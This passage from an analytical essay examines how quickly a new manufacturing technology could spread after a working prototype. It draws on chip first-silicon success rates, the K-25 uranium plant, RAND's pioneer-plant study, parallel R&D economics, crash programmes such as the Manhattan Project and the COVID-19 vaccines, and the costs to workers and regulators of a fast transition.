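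Governments could also forbid or slow an industrial explosion. Binder thinks few would do so for long, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer and stronger than one that didn't. This is a reason to expect that some country will eventually allow them, but it doesn't settle how many years countries might hesitate first. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" beside the uncertainty over whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. But the transition interval starts only when the technology works, so a few years could be most of it.

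People might also prefer to consume the output rather than reinvest it. A reader of the series asked, "who is buying a car every other day?" Another answered that rival powers could absorb any amount of production in an arms race. Binder calculates that an economy would still double every 20 months if it reinvested half its output, but Americans now consume about four-fifths of theirs.

Many economists raise a broader objection, the problem of weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so even unlimited output of most of them leaves total output limited by the rest. In their model, if AI continues the historical pattern, automation raises growth only to 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automated as quickly as the computer industry has, growth would explode, though not until around 2060.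 They measured past automation partly by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call heroic.

Binder replies that workers freed from the automated tasks could do the others. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a year, engineers would have a little over four years to automate the rest. The argument holds if most people can learn the remaining tasks, such as loading trucks. If the remaining work is repairing lithography machines, very few of the freed workers could do it, and the shortage would begin much sooner.

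## How much can be designed and tested in advance

Cheap engineering and fast factories shorten a transition only if the designs work. Phoenix's forty days and Binder's yearly doubling both start from working designs, but Kaehler doubted that anyone could get so many designs right on paper. The disagreement is about how many of a design's faults engineers can find by calculation and simulation before building it.

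Nobody can measure this share directly for a finished product, because that would mean counting faults that nobody has found yet. But companies do record whether the first version of a product worked, and simple arithmetic relates that result to the share.

### Why reliable parts fail together

Suppose a product has *n* new parts, each with a probability *p* of being right, and a mistake in one part makes a mistake in another no more likely. The chance that the whole product works is then:

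*chance that every part is right = pⁿ*

With 100 new parts, each 99% likely to be right, the product works only 37% of the time.

| New parts | Each 99% likely to be right | Each 99.9% | Each 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

Only new designs count here, so a thousand copies of one part count as a single part. This is why Phoenix could plan a factory of 18 trillion modules without making success hopelessly unlikely.

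The table doesn't account for parts that work alone but interfere with each other. A hundred parts form 4,950 pairs. If each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of clashing unexpectedly, the chance of success falls from 37% to 22%. With 200 parts it falls below 2%, because doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

Testing parts separately greatly reduces the first problem. If bench tests catch nine in ten of the mistakes that calculation missed, each part becomes 99.9% reliable, and the hundred-part product works about 90% of the time, ignoring clashes between parts.

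By the same reasoning, a first version can fail nearly every time even though simulation finds almost all of its serious faults. If an average of *m* serious faults remain after simulation, the chance that none remain is about *e⁻ᵐ*. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 serious faults. If designers find 99.9% of them, one remains on average and the first version works about 37% of the time. If they find 99.7%, three remain on average and the first version works about 5% of the time.

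### Computer chips

Chip design has about the best conditions for simulation of any industry. Designers understand transistors very well, reuse many tested blocks, and can run a design before anyone manufactures it. Siemens (2026) announced in April that its equipment had run trillions of cycles of an Nvidia design within days.

Even so, few chips are right the first time. Siemens, which sells chip-design software, and the Wilson Research Group have surveyed engineers since 2007. They ask about "first-silicon success", meaning that the first manufactured version is good enough to go into production. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens, 2026) found that only 5% of engineers working on custom chips reported it. The last column of the table uses the formula above to estimate how many serious faults per chip would produce each result.

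| Survey | First-silicon success | Serious faults left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 14.4% | 1.9 |
| 2026 | 5% | 3.0 |

Changes in who took the survey may explain part of the fall since 2020. In 2024 the organisers stopped recruiting from industry mailing lists and began using a sample provider, so Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against exact comparisons with earlier years. The 2024 and 2026 figures are more comparable. But only 320 of the 604 people in the 2026 survey worked on custom chips, and Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports especially strong participation from people designing processors and AI accelerators. The figure for ordinary chips is probably higher, because processors and AI accelerators are some of the hardest chips to get right.

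Simulators miss faults partly because they are slow. Days of simulation on the best equipment cover only minutes or hours of ordinary use, since a chip running at two billion cycles a second completes a trillion cycles in just over eight minutes. Engineers also can't test every case, because 300 bits of memory have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms, and a modern chip has many millions of bits.

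A simulator checks a design against a specification, so it also can't reveal that the specification itself is wrong. Engineers may also misunderstand the specification, or it may change halfway through. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of the design-software company Synopsys says that 70% of repeat runs in the 2024 survey were due to design errors that followed changes in the specification.

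Other faults come from the way parts interact. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips in which every block is correct and the software starts up properly in tests, but the finished product fails under real conditions. Separate teams had checked the software, the power supply and the security features, each with its own assumptions about the other parts. Kaehler's argument about interactions applies here even though the industry has decades of practice at preventing such faults. Harry Foster, who runs the survey, says the data do not establish any single cause for the decline.

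Some of the failures are a matter of choice. Schirrmeister says that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four repeat runs. A manager at Cadence, another design-software company, told Semiconductor Engineering that some customers had gone from one chip every eighteen months to four or five a year without hiring enough people to match. These companies could raise their success rate by simulating for longer, but they may do better to make the chip and see what fails. The 5% figure is therefore a good measure of what happens when firms have deadlines, but not of what simulation could achieve at its best. Any firm racing to build the first nanofactory would have deadlines too.

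Phoenix hoped that nanofactory users could work like the designers of field-programmable gate arrays, chips that engineers can reconfigure in seconds. In the 2024 survey, 87% of projects using these chips also had at least one serious bug in production, according to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*. Designers still have to find each bug, although being able to reload the chip makes it much cheaper to correct.

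AI may improve the odds of success, though it has not done so yet. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that in 2026, 82.8% of the engineers surveyed had moved beyond trials in using AI to check designs, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly into their work. Success rates still fell, but chips were also becoming more complicated, so these figures don't show how many more faults would have got through without AI.

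### The K-25 uranium plant

Kaehler mentions an apparent counterexample to his own argument, the K-25 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium for the wartime atomic bomb programme. He says it had no pilot plant and worked the first time. If so, engineers designed one of the largest factories in the world around an untried process, entirely on paper, and made no serious mistake.

Gaseous diffusion was simple in principle. Pumps pushed uranium hexafluoride gas against a thin metal membrane with billions of tiny holes per square inch. Molecules containing uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, are slightly lighter than the others and pass through slightly more often. Each stage could raise the concentration of uranium-235 by at most 0.43%, so the plant had 2,892 stages in a row. Thomas Graham had discovered the underlying law in 1829. By the end of 1941, researchers had separated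 the two kinds of molecule with a single stage, according to *Chapter X. The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion*, part of an official wartime history reproduced by Nuclear Weapon Archive.

Kaehler is only partly right about the pilot plant. According to the official history by the Manhattan District, the US Army organisation in charge, work began in July 1942 on buildings for a planned 15-stage pilot plant. The engineers then realised that they would have to design the main plant and order equipment before a pilot plant could give them full data, so they turned the pilot plant into a test floor for separate pieces of equipment. They found there, for example, that one type of pump seal tended to seize the shaft and destroy itself when the pump stopped.

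From April to December 1944 they also ran ten stages together on the test floor. The barrier wasn't ready, so they used perforated tubes, which reproduced the flow of gas but could not separate uranium. These tests showed that the equipment could stay airtight, which was essential because the gas reacts with moisture in the air. Engineers later ran one building of the main plant as a "54 stage pilot plant", and the history also mentions experimental pilot plants in the research programme. K-25 therefore had many of the tests a pilot plant would have provided, but some came after construction had started.

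The plant produced enriched uranium soon after its builders finished the first sections, but it was smaller than originally planned, so "worked the first time" is also too generous. OSTI's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, a history from the US Department of Energy, dates the first production to February 1945, and the Manhattan District's overview gives March. In August 1943 the Manhattan District had cut the target from 90% uranium-235 to 36.6%. This improved the plant's chances of working the first time because it left out the part with the most new designs. Above 36.6%, the engineers would have needed a different kind of converter, the vessel that held the barrier, and a different kind of pump.

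The barrier was the one component the engineers could not successfully design in advance. A company in Decatur, Illinois, had a factory for making one type, but in January 1944 the engineers abandoned that type because it was too hard to manufacture. They converted the factory to make another, and mass production took ten more months. According to the Nuclear Museum, the plant was a third complete before anyone had solved the barrier problem.

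The builders could go ahead without a barrier because they knew what it had to do. They could size the pumps and pipes for the expected flow of gas, then fit whatever barrier met the requirement. They also grouped the stages into cells of six, so operators could bypass a faulty cell while the rest of the plant kept running. They did not get everything right, and in 1947 they were replacing the main valve seats with a better material that had not been available during construction.

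K-25 is good evidence that engineers can design most of a very large plant before its most important part, in this case the barrier, exists. The plant repeated one basic kind of stage thousands of times, and its physics was more than a century old. Phoenix's nanofactory is similarly repetitive, but its fabricator is more like K-25's barrier than like the plant's pumps, and Phoenix knew much less about the fabricator than K-25's builders knew about what their barrier had to do.

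### What happened at 44 pioneer plants

A single success may be luck, but *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, covers 44 plants. The US government was considering plants to make synthetic fuel from coal and shale, and wanted to know how far to trust estimates of their cost and performance. Thirty-four companies supplied confidential records of chemical, oil and mineral plants in the United States and Canada. Most used some new technology, and a few were standard designs included for comparison.

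Companies usually assume that a plant will produce 85% to 95% of its design capacity. Merrow and Phillips's team had output figures for 43 plants and looked at months 7 to 12, after the normal start-up period. Twenty-two of the plants had not reached 85%, and nearly a quarter were producing half their design capacity or less. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94%, compared with 66% for the others. (A step is a unit that makes one chemical or physical change to the material.)

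Four facts about a plant explained 90% of the differences in output:

*output = 85.8 − 9.7 × new steps + 0.33 × measured equations − 4.1 × waste problems − 17.9 if the plant handles solids*

Output is a percentage of design capacity. The equations track the material and heat entering and leaving each step, and engineers use them to size the equipment. "Measured" is the percentage of these equations that engineers based on data from earlier plants instead of theory. Company engineers rated waste problems during development on a scale of 0 to 5.

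For a plant that handles liquids, with one new step, 70% of its equations measured and a waste score of 2, the formula predicts 91% of design capacity. For a plant that handles solids, with three new steps, 25% of its equations measured and the same waste score, it predicts only 39%.

With everything else equal, a plant designed with equations based entirely on measurements would produce 33 percentage points more than one designed with equations based entirely on theory. The designers were professional engineers working with ordinary chemistry, yet their calculations were a much worse guide than data from a working plant. Merrow and colleagues expected the equations to matter but were surprised by how much they added to the effect of new steps.

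Solids caused even more trouble. The 15 plants that handled them averaged 49% of design capacity, compared with 84% for the 28 that handled only liquids and gases. About half of this gap remains after allowing for the other three factors. Most of the other half arises because engineers had measured only 26% of the equations for the solids plants, compared with 69% for the others. Merrow and colleagues strongly suspected that the theory of how solids behave was much more primitive than the theory for liquids and gases.

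The RAND team expected trouble when companies connected proven steps in new ways, but accounting for this did not improve the prediction, which supports Phoenix against Kaehler. The total number of steps did not improve it either. The number of new steps mattered more than their share of the plant, as one would expect if any new step can stop the whole line. Engineers seem able to combine tested units fairly safely, at least when the units affect each other mainly through the materials that flow between them. The blocks of a modern chip affect each other in many more ways, which is probably why they cause more surprises.

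The formula calls for some caution because the companies chose which plants to offer, and the researchers tried many possible explanations on only 43 cases before settling on these four. A formula chosen this way usually fits its own data better than it predicts new cases. The large differences between groups of plants are more trustworthy than the exact coefficients.

In the same records, average output was about 40% of design capacity in the first three months after a plant opened and 72% in months 7 to 12, with little improvement towards the end of the year. Companies had planned about three and a half months for start-up, but it took seven on average and 34 in the slowest case. Merrow and colleagues thought that a plant still working badly after a year would need substantial new investment.

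| Stage | Average length in months |
|---|---|
| Research and development | 25 |
| Project definition | 14 |
| Engineering | 20 |
| Construction | 24 |
| Start-up | 7 |

Start-up took twice as long as planned, but it was still the shortest stage. If a typical project went through the stages one after another, it would take seven and a half years, with start-up taking less than a tenth of that time. Debugging may still have been a large part of the work, since engineers would already have found many faults during research and development.

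A shortfall in output would matter less for a nanofactory that could copy itself. At 72% of its design speed, it would take nearly 17 hours to make each copy instead of 12, and 33 doublings would take 23 days instead of 17. The danger to Phoenix's plan is that the factory could jam or make defective copies. Some of the RAND plants had problems so serious that their owners permanently lowered the official capacity, and most of those owners reported losing money.

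### Does early design speed development?

Freitas and Merkle argue in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that even a design that needs many corrections could be worth having early. They are replying to people who think it pointless to design an assembler that nobody can yet build. These critics hold that present laboratory methods are so primitive that even a complete and correct design would not bring the machine any closer. They think researchers should first learn to make small structures in the laboratory and leave the design of whole systems until later.

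Freitas and Merkle answer that nobody can judge how hard a machine is to build without at least one design to examine. Experimenters might, for example, see how to make only two of a first design's three components. The designers would then replace the third, publish again and get more criticism. They would also work backwards from the machine they wanted to simpler ones, until they reached one that existing tools could make. Experimenters would learn from an early design what to try next, even if nobody ever built it.

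Freitas and Merkle's historical examples are more mixed than they suggest. In 1919 Robert Goddard described how a rocket could carry a small payload to the Moon, though he said some preliminary experiments were still necessary. Detailed proposals for crewed rockets followed in the 1930s and 1940s. Freitas and Merkle think these designs gave politicians the confidence to pay for a Moon landing in the 1960s. That may be true, but the landing came fifty years after Goddard's paper.

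Freitas and Merkle's other example is the computer. Charles Babbage had detailed plans for a programmable mechanical computer by 1834 but never built it. Joseph Henry had made an electrical relay in 1831, and telegraph companies were using relays widely by the 1850s. Konrad Zuse built the first programmable digital computer in 1941, using about 2,600 relays. Freitas and Merkle conclude that Babbage could have brought the computer forward by almost a century if he had considered electrical parts and explained the benefits better.

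This is a good argument for comparing many designs, but Babbage's own design saved little time because it was for a different kind of machine from the one that eventually worked. In 1878 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science understood what his computer could do, but declined to recommend building it because the plans were incomplete and nobody knew what it would cost. Kaehler's investors would have hesitated for much the same reasons.

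Early design can make the prototype arrive sooner, by persuading people to fund it and showing them what to build. It can also shorten the work that remains after the prototype. Freitas and Merkle argue mainly for the first benefit, while Phoenix's forty-day figure depends on the second. A design that helped people build a fabricator ten years sooner might not shorten the transition interval at all, because that interval begins only when the fabricator works.

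### When designing ahead works

Designing ahead works best when engineers have already measured how the materials behave in the product's operating environment. Molecular manufacturing did not meet this condition when Phoenix (2005) wrote *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, which acknowledged that nobody had yet studied how to make machine parts on this scale reliable despite heat vibration and surface forces. Engineers could do some of that work before they had a fabricator, by making and testing individual parts. The RAND results suggest that such measurements would be more useful than further calculated design.

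Repeating a small number of new designs many times also helps, as does having modules that affect each other in only a few known ways. Phoenix's nanofactory does well on both. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also recommends that designers choose solutions with many similar, workable alternatives, so that a wrong assumption requires a small change instead of a fresh start. Spare parts help with random failures but not with design mistakes.

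Designers' oversights matter less when tests are cheap and fast. A programmer can afford a hundred failed attempts, but a company making an advanced chip can't, because the masks used to print each version cost tens of millions of dollars, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. The makers of a nanofactory that could build a prototype in a day would be closer to the programmer's position, at least once they had got through the early steps.

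Design-ahead fails when the rest of the design depends on a component that nobody has made. Phoenix wrote in 2005 that the engineering details of a factory would depend on the kind of molecular manufacturing used, "which could vary widely". The first fabricator might be made of folded chains such as DNA, of solids assembled in a liquid, or of diamond built up in a vacuum. He based his 2003 factory design on diamond. If the first fabricator were made of DNA, engineers could perhaps keep the general layout, with its spares and repeated modules, but they would have to redo most of the calculations of strength, heat and speed. They would have to do this after the prototype was built, and so would lose much of the time they had expected to save.

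## What an accelerated development programme can shorten

An accelerated programme, also called a crash programme, spends more money to finish sooner. It pursues several designs at once, runs stages in parallel and may build factories before anyone has shown that the product works. A programme with enough money could, for example, prepare a factory design for each kind of fabricator that might come first, and discard the ones it did not need. In an incremental programme, each step has to work, or be useful in itself, before the next begins, so engineers learn as they go and can sometimes earn money on the way.

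### The price of saving a month

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes three ways to shorten development. A programme can hire more people, although each extra person contributes less than the one before. It can start a test before it has all the results of the previous one. Or it can try several approaches at once, so that at least one is likely to succeed early.

Suppose engineers have three designs for a machine and need only one that works. Each design takes a year and $10 million to build and test, and has an even chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 87.5% however the engineers arrange the tests, but the cost and the time vary:

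| Schedule | Average cost | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One design a year | $17.5 million | 21 months | 36 months |
| One, then the other two | $20 million | 18 months | 24 months |
| Two, then the third | $22.5 million | 15 months | 24 months |
| All three at once | $30 million | 12 months | 12 months |

Cutting the average from 21 months to 15 costs about $830,000 for each month saved, while cutting it further to 12 costs $2.5 million for each month saved. The extra money pays for tests that would have been unnecessary if an earlier one had succeeded.

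*Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) shows that this pattern is fairly general. As a programme cuts its expected time, its expected cost rises faster and faster. Haste also costs more when the programme must be nearly certain of success. Running enough trials for a 99% chance of success all at once costs about 4.3 times as much as spreading them over 25 periods, compared with about 1.4 times as much for a 50% chance.

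Learning from failures makes the slow schedule more attractive. Suppose each failure in the example teaches the engineers enough to raise the next design's chance of working, first from 50% to 70% and then to 90%. Testing one design a year would then succeed 98.5% of the time, at an average cost of $16.5 million. Testing all three at once would still succeed only 87.5% of the time, because the engineers would have to choose every design before learning from any failure.

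The economist Richard Nelson worked out a case in which faster development seems to cost no extra money. An air force wants a new fighter, and a prototype takes 20 months and $10 million. Flight tests then show whether the design is good or poor. There is a 40% chance that it is good, and finishing it then takes another 20 months and $50 million. Finishing a poor design takes another 50 months and $100 million. With one prototype, the whole programme takes an average of 58 months and $90 million. Building two prototypes at once lowers the averages to 50.8 months and $88 million, because the second prototype often saves the air force from developing a poor design.

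Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of building the prototypes one after another. Building up to three in sequence costs $80.4 million on average, but the fighter takes 65.7 months. Building three at once costs $90.8 million and takes 46.5 months. The air force would therefore pay about $540,000 for each month saved, a good bargain if a month is worth $1 million to it, as Nelson assumed. Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) recommends parallel designs when the advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

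Evidence from real projects is less tidy, because hardly anyone develops the same product twice at different speeds. *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1971) studied the trade-off between time and cost for 29 new products. It also compared the time each project took with the most profitable time, a comparison that had to rely on managers' estimates.

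A much larger study, *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018), suggests the opposite. It examined 459 oil and gas projects and estimated that about 88% of them would have cost less if the companies had finished them sooner. Finishing one month sooner would have saved $6.3 million on average. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, had insisted to Scherer in the early 1960s that the quickest way was also the cheapest.

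Both findings can be right. A slow project keeps paying for offices, managers and idle equipment, so removing pointless delays saves both time and money. Scherer's trade-off begins once those delays are gone. Oil companies mostly build with proven technology, and the study found that acceleration was more efficient where managers were experienced and governments stable, which suggests that many of the delays were avoidable. Unknown physics would slow a team building the first fabricator more than avoidable delays would, so Scherer's result is probably the better guide.

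Money also can't shorten a chain of dependent steps beyond a certain point. Suppose that ten of the devices between Phoenix's fabricator and his nanofactory need correcting, that testing a correction takes a month, and that each correction has an even chance of working. Testing one correction at a time would take 20 months on average. Testing three at a time would reduce this to 11.4 months, but no number of extra teams could reduce it below ten, because each device has to work before it can build the next.

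### Three programmes that worked

The atomic bomb, wartime penicillin and the COVID-19 vaccines are the usual examples of what a crash programme can do, and all three relied on earlier discoveries.

| | Earlier discovery | Crash programme | Approximate spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Nuclear fission, 1938 | 1942–1945 | $2 billion |
| Penicillin | The drug's effect on bacteria, 1928 | 1941–1945 | $30 million on American plants |
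| COVID-19 vaccines | A stable form of the coronavirus spike protein, 2017 | 2020 | $18 billion for the US programme |

The Manhattan Project is the clearest case of parallel development. The US government initially backed five ways of making the explosive material, each of which officials expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. Scherer notes that the experts changed their ranking of the five methods several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 they considered the centrifuge one of the best, but it proved too difficult, and officials cancelled the plant in November 1942. The uranium for the Hiroshima bomb came from electromagnetic separation and gaseous diffusion, the method used at K-25.

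The project also worked on two kinds of bomb. This proved essential in 1944, when scientists found that the simpler gun design would not work with plutonium from their reactors. They could switch to an implosion design that colleagues had been studying since 1943. The first test took place in July 1945, less than three years after the army took charge.

Pursuing the methods in parallel meant officials didn't have to wait to find out which one worked, and building plants during the research saved more time. But the project only had to make a few bombs for one customer. It had no adoption stage, so it is weak evidence of how soon a general-purpose technology could come into widespread use.

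Penicillin went from its first patient at Oxford to widespread use in four years. Howard Florey's team treated that patient in February 1941 and took their methods to the United States that summer. American output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944, equivalent to doubling every two months. The Allies had enough for their wounded by the Normandy landings in June 1944, and American pharmacies began general sales in March 1945.

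The penicillin programme pursued two ways of making the drug. Some companies learned to grow the mould in deep tanks. Hundreds of chemists tried to synthesise the drug without mould, but nobody completed a synthesis until 1957. Deep-tank production succeeded quickly, partly because firms such as Pfizer already had years of practice in using moulds to make citric acid. The programme shortened the time needed to build a production system, but it could not shorten the twelve years between Alexander Fleming's discovery and the Oxford team's first successful experiments on mice, when few people were working on the drug.

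Scientists in China published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December that year. Design took only days because it built on earlier research. Most of the vaccines imitate the virus's spike protein, and researchers working on MERS, a related disease, had already found a way to hold such a protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise. Others had spent decades working on messenger RNA, which the first two authorised vaccines used to carry the instructions for making the protein.

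Companies also overlapped trials that they would normally have run one after another, and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Governments paid for much of this manufacturing, and would have lost the money if the vaccines had failed. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme, backed six vaccines, and by March 2021 American regulators had authorised three of them.

Pfizer's main trial enrolled about 44,000 people, so enough caught Covid-19 within a few months to show a difference between the vaccine and the placebo. A larger trial could not have shortened the three weeks between doses or the two months of safety monitoring that the American regulator wanted after the second dose. Distribution was fast but very uneven. By the end of 2021, more than half of the world's people had received at least one dose, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries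 had.

### Production before the tests are finished

Manufacture at risk is a bet that the design will work. Ignoring any delay caused by failure, it pays on average if:

*p × m × v > (1 − p) × L*

Here *p* is the chance that the design works, *m* is the number of months saved if it does, *v* is the value of each month, and *L* is the cost of the work thrown away if it does not. Suppose a $500 million factory would open three months earlier and would be worthless if the design failed. With a 50% chance of success, starting early pays only if a month is worth more than about $167 million. With a 90% chance, the threshold falls to about $19 million. A month without a vaccine in 2020 cost the world many billions, so starting early was worthwhile even with a low chance of success.

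Weapons programmes often take the same risk under less favourable conditions. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has described the results for decades. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2012) describes how the Missile Defense Agency tried to meet a 2002 presidential order to deploy a defence against ballistic missiles rapidly. The agency quickly put five interceptors in place but later had to refit that model extensively. In 2004, it committed to an improved model before it had finished developing the first.

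The improved interceptor failed both of its flight tests, and by then the agency had taken delivery of twelve. Two were used in the tests, and an official expected that correcting the other ten would cost about $180 million. The cost of the flight tests rose by much more, from $236 million to about $1 billion. The interceptor should have been ready in 2009, but commanders would not know whether they could use it until at least 2013. Failure therefore delayed the programme as well as making it more expensive, which the simple formula leaves out.

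The F-35 fighter had a similar history on a larger scale. The Pentagon began the programme in 2001, planning to develop, test and produce the aircraft at the same time. By 2012, according to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2012), the Pentagon had spent at least $373 million correcting aircraft it had already bought, and the first four production contracts had overrun by more than $1 billion. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2017) puts the start of full-rate production at 2019 instead of 2012 and reports that the first operational aircraft were five to six years late. The estimated cost of development had risen by 60%.

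The $373 million was only about a thousandth of the programme's expected total cost, so correcting finished aircraft cannot explain a seven-year delay. Engineers were also changing the design while the factory was trying to build it, which made efficient production difficult. GAO also says that the Pentagon knew too little about the aircraft's critical technologies when it started the programme. A more cautious schedule would have revealed many of the same problems when fewer aircraft needed correcting.

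The US military still buys equipment before finishing its design or testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that the US Army is putting most of nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets into storage because they do not meet soldiers' needs. The US Navy ordered six frigates for more than $3.4 billion before completing their basic design, and ended work on four of them in November 2025. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that the US Air Force approved production of the T-7 training jet in April 2026, although most of its development testing will not finish until April 2028. Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reports that the Air Force is also starting production of a new radar for the B-52 bomber after very little flight testing.

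GAO accepts some overlap. The 2012 missile review accepts that a programme may order slow-to-make materials early if it has nearly finished development testing and knows that the design works. Problems usually start when a programme is still inventing the technology while it develops the product. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of 40 programmes on a fast track meant to take no more than five years had entered it with immature technologies.

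### The crash programmes people forget

The atomic bomb, penicillin and the COVID-19 vaccines are a biased sample of accelerated programmes, because they became famous by succeeding. The search for an HIV vaccine has gone differently. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have one ready for testing in about two years, and in 1997 President Bill Clinton set a target of developing one within ten years. Both deadlines passed without a vaccine. The virus changes quickly and hides in the body's cells, and researchers had no equivalent of the stable spike protein to start from.

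GAO's cases have the opposite bias, because Congress asks it to look for waste. Nobody has a representative sample of crash programmes, so we can't calculate how often they succeed. Scherer says there is no systematic evidence even on how widely organisations use parallel approaches. Governments also tend to start crash programmes when experts already think success is likely. The successes are therefore good evidence that money can speed up a project once the science is nearly ready, but weak evidence that it can bring the science to that point.

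### How the type of programme changes the later stages

Building the prototype sooner does not shorten the transition interval, and may even lengthen it. A crash programme can get one machine working with handmade parts, expert operators and little concern for cost. Other firms then have to develop the suppliers, tools and standard designs needed to make the machine in quantity. An incremental programme develops many of these before the prototype exists.

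Suppose a crash programme builds a prototype in five years, but industry then needs ten more years to bring the technology into wide use (the transition interval). An incremental programme takes nine years to build its prototype, and its transition interval is four years. The crash programme produces its prototype four years earlier but reaches wide use two years later.

Phoenix used part of this reasoning when he told Rawstern that a fabricator project begun in 2010 would take three years, while one begun in 2003 would take four or five. The 2003 project would also cost billions of dollars, rather than well under one billion, because the theory was still at an early stage and researchers would have to try many approaches. He expected that by 2010 computers would be at least four times faster and optical microscopes might be able to show parts a few nanometres across. Researchers would also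 have done much more theoretical work, so they would know from the start roughly how the machine would work.

On these figures, the project begun in 2003 would have finished around 2008, and one begun seven years later would have finished around 2013. The wait would have shortened the work by only one or two years. It would mainly have saved money, because the later team would have paid for fewer dead ends. Phoenix was wrong about how soon anyone would build a fabricator, but his general point does not depend on the dates. It also applies to the steps after the fabricator, where better microscopes, for example, would help engineers find faults in the first few devices.

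Building on existing technology doesn't automatically get a new product to market sooner. Mansfield (1988), in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, compared 30 Japanese firms with 30 similar American ones. When the Japanese firms based a new product on technology from outside the firm, they took about 25% less time and spent about 50% less money than when they used their own. The American firms saved very little. They developed such products faster, but then took longer to bring them to market. In a larger sample of new products, Japanese firms devoted 44% of their spending to tools, equipment and factories, compared with 23% for American firms. How much firms gain from existing tools and designs probably depends on how well they adapt them for production.

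An incremental programme can also lose sight of its goal. *A Goal Postponed*, a fictional scenario from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, describes researchers who get better every year at building precise structures from silicon and DNA. The structures are so useful as sensors and electronics that investors lose interest in a machine that could build other machines. By 2022 a small group has a complete blueprint for one, but most people no longer care. Ordinary business practice makes this outcome plausible, though the story is not evidence that it would happen. The successful companies that GAO cites as models review each product at least every six months and drop immature technologies early. A company that followed this practice strictly would probably drop a machine like the one in the story.

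The COVID-19 vaccines combined years of research on coronaviruses and messenger RNA with a crash programme that governments paid for once the need was urgent. If a fabricator came out of decades of profitable work on DNA structures and single-atom tools, a government could likewise pay for the remaining steps all at once. The transition could then be much shorter than after a crash programme begun in 2003, because many of the suppliers, instruments and trained engineers would already be in place.

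## How transition speed sets the time to adjust

A shorter transition brings a technology's benefits sooner but gives workers and governments less time to prepare. Even if two transitions end with the same machines in people's homes, one can do much more harm than the other along the way.

Suppose an occupation employs a million people, and a new technology will eventually remove half of the jobs. About 4% of the workers leave each year anyway, mostly to retire or change careers. If the jobs disappeared at a steady percentage rate over 20 years, employers would not have to dismiss anyone. If the jobs disappeared over 10 years instead, employers would have to dismiss about 210,000 people, and over two years, about 440,000.

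Workers who lose their jobs in a mass layoff can take many years to recover. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, found that long-serving workers who lost their jobs at struggling Pennsylvania firms were still earning about 25% less than expected five years later. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), by Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, found that men in mass layoffs lost a total of 1.4 years' earnings if national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years' earnings if it was above 8%. These layoffs had many causes besides new technology, and a booming economy might create jobs faster. But if a fast transition put many people out of work at once, each would probably lose more than if the layoffs were spread out.

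### Collingridge's dilemma

Governments also have to decide when to regulate. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, drawing on cases such as nuclear power, pollution and the car. While a technology is new, nobody knows what it will do, so in Collingridge's words, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). By the time the harms are clear, so many people and firms depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

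Collingridge called the later condition entrenchment. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, point out that he is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. The dates matter a great deal here, because a rule based on good evidence arrives in time only if:

*time until the effects are clear + time to make the rule ≤ time until entrenchment*

Suppose a technology's effects first become visible a third of the way through the transition, researchers need another year to establish them, and the technology is entrenched by the end. The last column of the table shows how much time governments would then have to make rules before that point.

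| Transition interval | Effects established after | Time left to make rules |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 11 years | 19 years |
| 10 years | 4 years 4 months | 5 years 8 months |
| 3 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 3 months | 13 months | None |

A long transition has a middle period when people know enough to act and can still change the technology. On these assumptions, a transition that takes less than 18 months has no such period.

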